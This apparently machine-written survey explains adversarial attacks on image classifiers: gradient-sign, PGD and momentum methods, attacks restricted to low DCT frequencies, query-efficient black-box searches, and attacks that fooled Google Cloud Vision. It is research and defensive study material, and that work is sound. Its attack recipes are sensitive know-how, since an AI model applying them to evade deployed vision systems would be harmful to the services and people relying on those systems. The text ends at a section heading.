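# Optimizable image filters as adversarial perturbations: low-frequency distortions that fool classifiers

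## Pixel perturbations, image filters and spatial frequency

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, found by optimisation or search, that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, where the change can be too small for a person to notice. Most research studies pixel-wise attacks, in which the attacker can change every pixel value independently, with a limit only on the size of each change. Other attacks have far fewer adjustable parameters. The attacker may add only slowly varying patterns to the image, or may apply a blur, a reweighting of spatial frequencies or a shift in light or colour to the whole image, and tune the settings until the classifier fails. Some of these distortions affect only the coarse structure of an image, but a blur mostly preserves coarse structure and removes fine detail.

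### Classifiers and attackers

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns one label from a fixed list. Networks trained on the ImageNet photograph collection usually take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, represented as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss $L(x, y)$, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the correct label $y$. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

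Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, define an untargeted adversarial example as an input $x' = x + \delta$, with an imperceptible perturbation $\delta$, for which $f(x') \neq f(x)$. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. The attack success rate is the share of tested images on which the attack succeeds.

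Researchers have no agreed formula for "imperceptible", so they limit the size of the perturbation instead. The most common limit is the L-infinity bound $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, each value may move by up to eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this bound as one of many ways to define the changes an attacker may make, and call for richer notions of similarity between images. Filter attacks apply such notions, since a change in brightness can exceed any reasonable $\epsilon$ and still leave a picture that people recognize easily.

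Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they have its weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, they have neither, and *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) describes how to attack without them. Attackers can estimate the gradient from the scores the model returns to many queries, or use only its final labels. They can also build the perturbation on a substitute model and then try it on the target. Transferability is how often such perturbations also fool the target.

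### Gradient-sign attacks

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value, that gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, kept only the sign of each slope and moved every value by the full allowance:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It is easiest to see why such a crude step works in a linear model, whose score is the weighted sum $w \cdot x$. Adding $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with $n$ even though the bound on each pixel stays fixed. For $n = 150{,}528$, $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the shift is about 10.5, although no pixel has visibly changed.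 Goodfellow and colleagues used that $\epsilon$, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, to change the prediction of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear that small changes add up in the same way.

A single step trusts the slope at the starting point too far. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

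$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the permitted range back into it. Under an L-infinity bound this is clipping, which Zhang, Luo and colleagues write as $\min(\max(\cdot,\, x-\epsilon),\, x+\epsilon)$ in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the bound. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) distinguishes it from iterated FGSM by this random start and the clipping. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, which is why PGD is the standard benchmark for unrestricted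 pixel-wise attacks.

A strong attack on one model can be a poor attack on the next. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, built perturbations on the network Inception v3 and tried them on Inception v4. One-step FGSM fooled the first network on 72.3% of images and the second on 28.2%. The iterated form reached 100% on the first and only 22.8% on the second. Their explanation is that iteration overfits: it follows the quirks of one model's loss into a poor local maximum. The remedy, the momentum iterative method (MIM, or MI-FGSM), keeps a running direction $g$ and steps along its sign:

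$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x^t, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep; at $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to iterated FGSM. Dong and colleagues set $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ for $T$ steps, so the total perturbation cannot exceed the bound, while *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) writes the same step with an explicit clip. Momentum kept the success rate on Inception v3 at 100% and raised the transfer rate to Inception v4 to 48.8%.

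### Spatial frequency, the DCT and convolution

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness varies across an image. It can be measured in cycles per image, so a picture that goes from light to dark and back four times across its width has a frequency of four. Researchers who study human vision tend to use cycles per degree of visual angle, which also depends on the viewing distance. An image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles across its width, with brightness alternating from each pixel to the next.

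The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a weighted sum of cosine patterns. For a row of $N$ pixels, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, give the weight of pattern $k$ as

$$D[k] = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N},$$

with $\lambda_0 = \sqrt{1/N}$ and $\lambda_k = \sqrt{2/N}$ for the rest. Pattern 0 is constant, and pattern $k$ completes $k/2$ cycles across the row. For a whole image the patterns are products of a horizontal and a vertical cosine. The transform loses nothing: an inverse (IDCT) restores the pixels, and the sum of squares is the same before and after.

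Convolution replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours, using the same small table of weights, called the kernel, at every pixel. By the convolution theorem, this is equivalent to multiplying each frequency of the image by a fixed number, called its gain. The general theorem applies to the Fourier transform, which is closely related to the DCT but uses sines as well as cosines. It also holds for the DCT when the kernel is symmetric and the image is mirrored at its borders.

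For example, the pixel row (10, 20, 30, 40) rises steadily, while (20, 30, 20, 30) alternates. Blurring the second row with the kernel (¼, ½, ¼) gives (22.5, 25, 25, 27.5).

| DCT pattern | Ramp | Flickering row | Gain of the blur | Flickering row after the blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 1.00 | 50.0 |
| 1 | −22.3 | −3.8 | 0.85 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| 3 (fastest) | −1.6 | −9.2 | 0.15 | −1.4 |

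Almost all of the ramp's variation is in pattern 1, and most of the flickering row's is in pattern 3. Each number in the last column is the flickering row's number multiplied by the gain. A gain of 1 leaves a frequency unchanged, and a sharpening kernel has gains above 1 at high frequencies.

### PSNR and LPIPS

Attacks without a common $\epsilon$ need another measure of size. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the average squared change with the largest possible pixel value. For an image of width $w$ and height $h$ with three colour channels it is

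$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{3wh \cdot 255^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}$$

in decibels, and higher means a smaller change. An attack that moves every value by exactly eight steps scores 30.1 dB. A score of 20 dB corresponds to a typical change of 25.5 steps, a tenth of the full range. Because the DCT preserves the sum of squares, PSNR takes no account of frequency: a faint slow shadow and a fine grain of equal energy get the same score, however differently they look.

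LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, is meant to fix this. It runs both images through a trained network and compares the internal activations, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Lower scores mean the images are more alike. *Frequency-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Deep Learning Models against Image Corruptions* (Machiraju, Herzog and Frossard, 2023) cites an average LPIPS of about 0.13 and a maximum of about 0.45 over a standard benchmark of fog, blur, noise and similar damage. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026), compressing a picture with an image generator's encoder and decoding it again, with no attack, gave a PSNR of 25.98 dB and an LPIPS of 0.118. The finished attack, which works through the same decoder, gave 22.26 dB and 0.235.

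### What "filtering" can mean

The literature uses "filter" for operations that have little in common, and the differences decide which frequencies an attack can change.

An attacker can filter the perturbation. The image keeps all its detail, and the attacker adds a pattern made only of slow cosines. Guo and colleagues search in such a subspace, which they define by a frequency ratio $r$, the fraction of DCT frequencies kept along each axis. Written with an L-infinity bound, the problem is

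$$\max_{v}\; L\big(x + \mathrm{IDCT}(v),\, y\big) \quad \text{with } \lVert \mathrm{IDCT}(v)\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $v$ is zero outside the lowest frequencies. At $r = 1/8$ on a 224-pixel image, nothing above 13.5 cycles per image along either axis remains. That ceiling is only as good as the optimiser, though. Many attacks filter the gradient and then take its sign, and the sign of a slow wave is a square wave, which carries about 19% of its energy in faster harmonics. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this leak in their own frequency-limited PGD, and Zhang and colleagues found it serious enough to build a version without the sign and clip operations. A stated cut-off may therefore describe the search better than it describes the finished perturbation.

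Filtering the image itself is a different matter. Here the attacker chooses a gain $g$ for each frequency and solves

$$\max_{g}\; L\big(\mathrm{IDCT}(g \odot \mathrm{DCT}(x)),\, y\big) - \lambda\, d(x', x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $x'$ is the filtered image and $d$ is some measure of difference, weighted by $\lambda$. The perturbation is the filtered image minus the original, so each frequency of the image enters it with the factor $g - 1$. In the four-pixel example the blur produces the perturbation (2.5, −5, 5, −2.5), which flickers as fast as the row it smoothed. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured the same thing on photographs: the difference between a blurred image and its original has a high share of high-frequency energy, whereas fog and loss of contrast change mostly low frequencies.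 A filter of this kind also has nothing to work on where the image has no energy. It can rescale a texture but cannot put one on a blank wall.

A colour or tone filter, of the sort found in photo-editing software, is not a convolution at all. It maps old pixel values to new ones through a curve $T$ with parameters $\theta$, without regard to the neighbours:

$$\max_{\theta}\; L\big(T_\theta(x),\, y\big).$$

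In practice the attacker also limits how far the curve may bend. If $T$ is a straight line, as in a simple contrast change, it scales all the non-constant frequency components of the image by the same factor. For these components, the perturbation's spectrum is a scaled copy of the image's, which in photographs lies mostly at low frequencies. If $T$ bends, new frequencies appear. For example, squaring a cosine gives a constant plus a cosine of twice the frequency. A filter that varies smoothly with brightness therefore need not produce a perturbation that varies smoothly across the image.

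### How many numbers the attacker sets

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels the methods compare as follows.

| What the attacker sets | Free parameters | Frequencies open to change |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel value | 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 | All |
| Low DCT coefficients of an added pattern, r = 1/8 | 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 | Lowest eighth along each axis |
| Gains in a filter bank for brightness | 56 × 56 = 3,136 | All that the image contains |
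| One 3 × 3 kernel per colour channel | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | All that the image contains, but with gains that vary smoothly from one frequency to the next |

The filter bank is the one Machiraju and colleagues use on ImageNet, and the kernels are those of Warnecke and Rieck. A perturbation with few parameters is not necessarily low-frequency. The 27 kernel weights can alter the finest detail, as can the filter bank, which has more parameters than the low-frequency pattern. The parameter counts are also not directly comparable, because pixel values, DCT coefficients and the bank's gains are fitted separately to each image, while Warnecke and Rieck fit one set of kernels to a training set and then apply it to images not used in the fitting.

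### Where pixel-wise attacks put their energy

How much a restriction to low frequencies limits an attack depends on where an unrestricted attack would concentrate its energy. The traditional view is that it would do so at high frequencies. Zhang and colleagues call it a consensus that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise, although they also cite evidence against it. This belief inspired defences that compress or blur the input.

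Yin and colleagues weakened the claim that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency in 2019. They ran PGD on a normally trained network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of images 32 pixels wide, and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. The energy was spread evenly across all frequencies, and looked high-frequency only in comparison with natural images, whose energy is concentrated at low frequencies. On a network with adversarial training, meaning one trained on perturbed inputs so that it resists them, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies and resembled natural images. They also cautioned that the spectrum depends on how the attacker builds the perturbation, so adversarial examples have no single characteristic spectrum.

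Maiya and colleagues then compared datasets. They took the gradient of the model's top score with respect to the perturbation, applied the DCT and averaged over images. For normally trained networks, the response was concentrated at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but at low-to-middle frequencies on ImageNet and its reduced version, TinyImageNet, even without adversarial training. The difference remained when they shrank the images and when they switched from ResNet-18 to VGG-16. They concluded that the dataset determines which frequencies the model responds to. This conclusion is limited because the gradient shows which frequencies the model reacts to, but the sign operation then spreads energy to other frequencies before the perturbation is finished. Both architectures were also convolutional networks, which build their output from small learned kernels. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding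 and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes the frequency distribution to the combination of the dataset and the model's own frequency bias.

Results on vision transformers, which compare patches of the image with one another, suggest that the frequencies at which adversarial perturbations do harm depend partly on the model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, passed adversarial images through a low-pass filter and gradually widened it to admit higher frequencies. With convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to around 40% as the picture became legible, then fell to zero as the middle and high frequencies were restored. With transformers, accuracy began to fall at low and middle frequencies. The pattern for convolutional networks also held on Tiny ImageNet, which seems to conflict with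 the low-to-middle response that Maiya and colleagues reported on that dataset. However, the two tests measure different things, and a narrow low-pass filter also ruins clean images, which hides any harm the lowest frequencies do. Chen and colleagues did not test full-size ImageNet.

Measurements of finished perturbations still show considerable high-frequency content. *TESSER* (2025) reports that an existing attack built on vision transformers had 53–56% of its spectrum outside the central low-frequency band. That figure comes from a logarithmic spectrum, which inflates the share of weak components. Shaar and colleagues averaged power spectra over 100 ImageNet-type images and found that pixel-wise attacks kept broader high-frequency content than their own attack through an image decoder. The older description therefore had some basis, but it overgeneralized a tendency that varies with the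 data, the network and the attack.

Models can also be vulnerable outside the frequency band an attack favors. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricted PGD to one band at a time on vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. The low-frequency attack succeeded in 79% of cases and the high-frequency attack in 82%.

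## Restricting an added perturbation to low frequencies

The simplest low-frequency attack adds a pattern of low-frequency cosine waves to the image. Guo and colleagues developed it mainly to reduce the number of queries needed to attack models whose gradients the attacker cannot compute.

### Building the pattern

The DCT of one colour channel, $d$ pixels on a side, is a $d \times d$ table of weights with the slowest patterns in the top-left corner. The attacker picks a frequency ratio $r$, fills the top-left $rd \times rd$ block with numbers $v$, leaves every other entry at zero, and transforms back to pixels:

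$$V_{i,j} = \begin{cases} v_{i,j} & \text{if } 0 \le i, j < rd \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \Delta = \mathrm{IDCT}(V).$$

The result $\Delta$ is the perturbation, and each colour channel has its own block. Filling the block with random numbers gives low-frequency noise. An attacker with gradient access can do better by tuning the numbers, which requires the derivative of the loss $\ell$ with respect to each one.

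That slope is easy to get. Raising $v_{i,j}$ a little adds a faint copy of one cosine pattern to the whole image. The effect on the loss is a sum over all pixels, in which each pixel contributes its own slope times the value of the pattern at that point. The DCT computes exactly these sums, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = \left[\mathrm{DCT}\!\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \Delta}\right)\right]_{\text{top-left } rd \times rd}.$$

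The attacker computes the ordinary pixel gradient, applies the DCT and drops the high-frequency terms. The rest of the attack can stay the same.

Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, had derived the same projection a few months earlier, in a more general form. They collect the permitted patterns as the columns of a matrix $D$ and replace the gradient with $DD^{T}\nabla_x \ell$. The columns can be low-frequency cosines, coarse wavelets or the principal components of an image. They wanted to get past defences that discard part of the image before classifying it, so they put the whole perturbation in the part that the defence keeps.

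### Random noise and white-box attacks on ResNet-50

Guo and colleagues first tested random noise, without any optimisation. They added it to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often ResNet-50, a convolutional network, changed its prediction. Within each comparison, the noise had the same total energy and differed only in its frequency ratio $r$. Noise spread over all frequencies ($r = 1$) fooled the network least often, and noise with $r$ near 1/8 fooled it most often. On average, the network is therefore more sensitive to noise energy concentrated at low frequencies than to the same energy spread over the whole spectrum. However, noise of equal energy can differ in visibility, and the test did not involve human viewers.

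A good average direction is not the same as a good best direction, and a white-box attacker looks for the best one. To see what such an attacker loses, Guo and colleagues restricted the Carlini-Wagner attack. This attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty

$$\max\Big(Z_y - \max_{y' \ne y} Z_{y'} + \kappa,\; 0\Big),$$

where $Z$ holds the network's raw scores for the classes. The penalty falls to zero once some wrong class beats the correct class $y$ by the margin $\kappa$. In the table below, the cut-offs assume a 224-pixel image, and the PSNR follows from the reported mean squared error (MSE) for pixel values between 0 and 1.

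| r | Weights to set | Fastest pattern along an axis (cycles per image) | Success rate | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 111.5 | 100% | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 45.6 dB |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 13.5 | 100% | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 41.6 dB |
| 1/16 | 588 | 6.5 | 95.5% | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 37.9 dB |
| 1/32 | 147 | 3 | 56.0% | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 38.1 dB |

Going from $r = 1$ to $r = 1/8$ removes 98% of the free parameters and raises the squared error by 4 dB. The typical change per pixel value rises from about 1.3 to 2.1 of the 255 brightness steps. Guo and colleagues describe the error as roughly three times larger (their figures give 2.5) and call the restricted perturbations near-optimal. That seems fair for $r = 1/8$, but not for much smaller $r$. At $r = 1/32$ the attack fails on almost half of the images, though it is still remarkable that it can fool the network on the rest with only 147 numbers and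 no frequency above three cycles across the image. The error is slightly lower there, probably because it is averaged only over the images on which the attack succeeded, which would be the easier ones.

### Why a smaller search space saves queries

When the attacker has gradients, the restriction makes the perturbation larger and brings no benefit in this test. It helps when the attacker has to find a direction by trial and error.

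Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, give the clearest account of why. Their attacker sees only the model's final label. Starting from an image right on the border between two classes, the attacker tries $B$ small random perturbations, notes on which side of the border each one lands, and averages them, with a minus sign for those on the wrong side. The average is an estimate of the gradient. Its expected cosine similarity to the true gradient, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, approaches

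$$c\,\rho\,\sqrt{B/n}$$

for very small perturbations. Here $n$ is the number of dimensions from which the attacker samples, $\rho$ is the fraction of the gradient's length that lies within them, and $c$ is a constant between $2/\pi$ and 1.

For a full 224-pixel colour image and 100 queries, the formula gives a similarity of about 0.02, so the estimate is nearly all noise. Sampling from fewer dimensions reduces $n$ but also reduces $\rho$, and if the attacker picks the dimensions at random, the two effects cancel. A subspace helps only if it holds more of the gradient than a random subspace of the same size would. Li and colleagues report a subspace with one sixteenth of the dimensions and $\rho = 0.5$, which doubles the similarity. (They put the result at about 0.06, but their formula gives at most 0.052 for these values.) Because the similarity grows with the square root of $B$, doubling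 it has the same effect as using four times as many queries.

The frequency responses that Maiya and colleagues measured make low-frequency cosines a natural candidate for the perturbation on ImageNet, but the formula gives no reason to expect the same benefit on CIFAR-10.

#### The boundary attack

Guo and colleagues tested the idea on two existing attacks. The boundary attack, like that of Li and colleagues, uses only the final label. It starts from a random image that the model already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original photograph:

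1. Add random noise to the current image.
2. Rescale the result so that it is no further from the photograph than before.
3. Move a little closer to the photograph.
4. Keep the new image only if the model still misclassifies it.

The low-frequency version draws the noise in step 1 from the top-left DCT block and changes little else. Guo and colleagues counted a run as successful once the MSE fell below 0.001, which corresponds to 30 dB or a typical change of eight brightness steps. The median low-frequency run needed 1,128 queries, compared with 4,020 for the ordinary attack.

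Part of this reduction in queries comes from making one query per iteration instead of two. The ordinary attack queries the model once after adding the noise and again after the move, because it uses the first answer to adjust the size of the noise. Guo and colleagues fixed that size in the low-frequency version, so it needed only one query. The median number of iterations falls from about 2,010 to about 1,128, a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.6 for queries. A large fixed step may work only because low-frequency noise succeeds so often, in which case the choice of frequencies also contributes to the remaining factor of two, but the experiment does not separate these effects.

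The restriction applies to the noise, not the starting image. Step 3 shrinks all frequencies of the remaining difference equally, so any fine detail in that difference fades only as low-frequency steps gradually replace it.

#### Evolution strategies

Natural evolution strategies, or NES, needs more information, namely the value of the loss for each query. It estimates the gradient at the current image $z$ from $m$ noise samples $\eta_i$ of width $\sigma$:

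$$\nabla \approx \frac{1}{m\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(z + \eta_i)\,\eta_i.$$

The estimate is a weighted sum of the noise samples, so if every sample is low-frequency, the estimate is too. Guo and colleagues used NES for the harder task of making the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label. Restricting the noise to low frequencies reduced the median number of queries among successful runs from 22,389 to 12,444 and raised the success rate within 100,000 queries from 94.7% to 98.6%. But they set $r = 1/2$, which on a 224-pixel image allows patterns of up to 55.5 cycles along each axis. This restriction is mild, so the result provides little evidence about perturbations as smooth as those in the earlier tests.

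#### One cosine at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced an even simpler search, called SimBA. The attacker picks a pattern at random, adds a fixed amount of it to the image, and keeps the change if the classifier's probability for the correct class falls. Otherwise, the attacker tries subtracting the pattern. When each pattern was a single pixel in a single colour, adding or subtracting it lowered the probability for 73% of patterns, compared with 98% for low-frequency cosines.

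| Attack | What the model returns | Goal | Median queries without the restriction | Median queries at low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | Label | Any wrong label | 4,020 | 1,128 |
| NES (r = 1/2) | Loss | Chosen label | 22,389 | 12,444 |
| SimBA | Class probabilities | Any wrong label | 944 | 582 |
| SimBA | Class probabilities | Chosen label | 7,038 | 4,854 |

The last row leaves out a drawback of the cosine version of SimBA, which still had no success on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the single-pixel version eventually succeeded on every image. The white-box results showed the same trade-off, with a small subspace that contains a good solution for most images but not all.

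The SimBA numbers may also be hard to reproduce. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) reports a re-run of the cosine version on ImageNet that succeeded on 86.9% of images with an average of about 2,112 queries, compared with the originally reported 97.8% and 1,283 queries. The technique is still in use. *AdvSplat* (2026) perturbs only the lowest-frequency cosines in each block of an image so that it needs fewer queries to attack models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs.

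#### Google Cloud Vision

Guo and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision, which returns a list of concepts for each image. They defined success as replacing the top concept with one that had not been on the list, at an MSE of at most 0.001. On one photograph, the low-frequency boundary attack changed the top concept from "dog breed" to "close-up" with no visible difference. The perturbation was already fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries, which would have cost $1.50 at the price given in the SimBA paper. The ordinary boundary attack had not found a small enough perturbation after 8,000 queries. This example shows that the method can work on a commercial system, but not how often it does.

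### Perlin noise

A perturbation can favor low frequencies without any explicit cut-off. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, replaced the noise in the boundary attack with Perlin noise, a smooth random texture that computer-graphics programmers use to draw clouds and terrain. Shuffling a list of 256 numbers gives a new pattern each time. They expected the patterns to look much like those of Guo and colleagues, and they had a similar motive: many defences of the time removed fine noise, and a smooth pattern should survive that. (Guo and colleagues found that theirs survived JPEG compression and reduced bit depth.)

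Brunner and colleagues tested the boundary attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, allowing it 15,000 queries per photograph to make the network Inception v3 assign a chosen wrong class. They counted a success when the perturbation was no larger than a change of 0.05 in every pixel value, or about 26 dB. The plain attack succeeded on 33% of the images, and switching to smooth Perlin noise raised this to 57%. Two other changes, each used alone, helped less. Concentrating the noise where the current image differs most from the photograph gave 44%, and steering it with gradients from a substitute model gave 38%. All three together gave 85%.

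That comparison changed only the type of noise, so it isolates the effect of frequency better than the boundary-attack medians of Guo and colleagues do. A cruder experiment also supports this effect. Brunner and colleagues entered a public competition with an attack that only guesses, adding random noise of a given size and trying a smaller size whenever a guess works. With 1,000 queries per image against the five strongest defended models, the median perturbation length was 11.15 with ordinary noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise, which was enough for a place among the top ten untargeted attacks.

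Brunner and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, with goals closer to what a real attacker might want. After 346 queries, the service labelled a picture of a person "bear" and no longer returned any labels related to a person. After 1,000 queries, it no longer reported the pedestrians in a street scene. They admit that the perturbation in the first image is visible, but they judged both perturbations small enough for an unsuspecting viewer to miss.

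### Limiting the perturbation and smoothing the gradient

The restricted Carlini-Wagner attack fixes the weights above the cut-off at zero, so the finished perturbation cannot contain fast patterns, except any added by clipping to the valid pixel range. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) also impose a hard limit in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, by masking the perturbation's DCT both during and after the optimisation.

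Other attacks smooth the gradient instead. The standard example comes from Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. They wanted a perturbation that would still work if the image shifted by a few pixels, and so would depend less on the quirks of one model. Computed directly, this means averaging the gradients of many shifted copies, 441 of them for shifts of up to ten pixels each way. They avoid the expense by assuming that a convolutional network responds almost identically to an image and to a slightly shifted copy. The average then reduces to one gradient convolved with a kernel $W$, for example a Gaussian blur:

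$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The blur removes high-frequency patterns from the gradient, but the sign operation that follows turns every value into $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. Where the blurred gradient changed gradually through zero, the result jumps abruptly between these two values.

The 19% leak mentioned earlier comes from the faster cosines that make up a square wave:

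$$\mathrm{sign}(\cos t) = \frac{4}{\pi}\left(\cos t - \tfrac{1}{3}\cos 3t + \tfrac{1}{5}\cos 5t - \dots\right).$$

Taking the sign of a sine wave produces a square wave with $8/\pi^2$ of its energy at the original frequency and the rest at odd multiples of that frequency (three, five, seven and so on). Energy also spreads to higher frequencies in a row of only eight pixels. For example, DCT pattern 1 is a smooth half-wave that falls from 0.98 to −0.98, and its sign is (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1).

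| DCT pattern | Share of energy before the sign step | Share of energy after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 82% |
| 3 | 0% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 5% |
| 7 (fastest) | 0% | 3% |

Whether the new frequencies exceed a stated limit depends on the original wave's frequency. With a cut-off of 13.5 cycles per image, the next component of a four-cycle wave is at 12, within the limit, while that of a ten-cycle wave is at 30. A real gradient mixes many waves, so the exact shares will differ, but the sharp edges remain.

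Attackers accept the leak because the sign step makes full use of the L-infinity bound. If the smoothed gradient is a cosine, a square wave of height $\epsilon$ raises the loss, to a first approximation, by 27% more than a cosine of the same height. Filtering the square wave again would leave a cosine that peaks at $1.27\epsilon$, above the bound, and scaling it back down would lose the advantage. Clipping causes a milder leak because it flattens the peaks of a wave. NES clips its perturbations to an L-infinity bound, so even a search that uses only low-frequency noise can produce a perturbation slightly outside its band.

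### Choosing the cut-off

No single value of $r$ suits every image. When Guo and colleagues ran the boundary attack with fixed values, large ones made quick progress for the first 2,500 iterations and then stalled, while small ones were slower but ended with small perturbations. They therefore chose $r$ with Hyperband, an algorithm that selects settings by elimination. It starts several runs at each of $r$ = 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, stops the worse half after every 500 iterations, and continues until only one value remains. SimBA uses a simpler rule, starting with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adding another 1/32 whenever it has tried them all without success.

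A more recent attack takes its frequencies from the photograph itself. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided images into small blocks, applied the DCT to each, and added noise to one frequency at a time, testing ResNet-50, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained network. In all three, the damage decreased from low to high frequencies, with some oscillation, which suggests that the pattern Guo and colleagues saw in 2018 is not limited to ordinary convolutional networks.

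Liu and colleagues start an attack with noise in which each frequency varies as much as it does across the blocks of the photograph. They justify this with a correlation between a frequency's natural variation and the model's sensitivity to it. The correlation is strong for the transformer (0.81 for brightness, higher for colour), but for ResNet-50 it is only 0.03 in brightness, the channel to which the models are most sensitive. Even so, the noise gives good starting points on ResNet-50, at an average L-infinity distance of 0.078 from the original image, compared with 0.363 for ordinary Gaussian noise. The attack also chooses the block size for each image and model, which sets how coarse the pattern is. However, Liu and colleagues then take the sign of the noise, and they chose block-wise noise partly because networks are vulnerable to the artefacts that blocks create, so the perturbation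 has hard edges by design.

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, fit the cut-off by gradient descent, for a different purpose. They add perturbations to photographs so that image generators such as Stable Diffusion cannot edit them convincingly. The person who wants to edit the picture can try to clean it first, with JPEG compression or a denoising model, and this usually works because the protective noise is too fine to pass for part of the photograph. BlurGuard blurs the noise, by a different amount in each region:

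$$\hat{x} = x + \sum_{r=1}^{R} M_r \odot \mathcal{G}(\delta; \sigma_r).$$

In this formula, $r$ is the index of a region found by a segmentation model, not a frequency ratio. $M_r$ is 1 inside region $r$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\mathcal{G}$ is a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma_r$. The blur has no sharp frequency cut-off. At a width of one pixel, it halves the amplitude of patterns with about 42 cycles across a 224-pixel image and weakens finer ones more.

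Kim and colleagues fit the blur widths first. They split the spectrum into bands, compare the energy of the protected image in each band with that of the original, and minimise the largest gap. Then they fix the widths and optimise $\delta$ to disrupt the generator. When they also optimised the widths for the attack, the blur weakened and more high-frequency noise came through. They scale the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign, since taking the sign would add noise to a gradient that the blur has already altered.

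On 80 ImageNet photographs, BlurGuard kept 92.9% of its effect after the most damaging clean-up, while four earlier methods kept between 38.5% and 48.4%. These percentages somewhat overstate its advantage, because BlurGuard was the weakest of the five before any cleaning. Its score on FID, a distance between sets of images that measures how far the edits went astray, fell from 116.2 to 107.9, while the best rival's fell from 255.6 to 98.3. BlurGuard thus ends about 10% ahead after cleaning, but its effect on uncleaned images is much weaker.

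The learned widths seem to matter. In the same test, with the rest of the method unchanged, the score after cleaning was 65.9 with no blur, 94.0 with a fixed width of one pixel, and 96.6 with one learned width for the whole image. The full method, which learns a separate width for each region, scored 107.9. The best cut-off therefore varies within a photograph as well as between photographs, since a textured region can hide high-frequency noise that would be visible against a clear sky.

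## Learning how much to amplify or weaken each frequency

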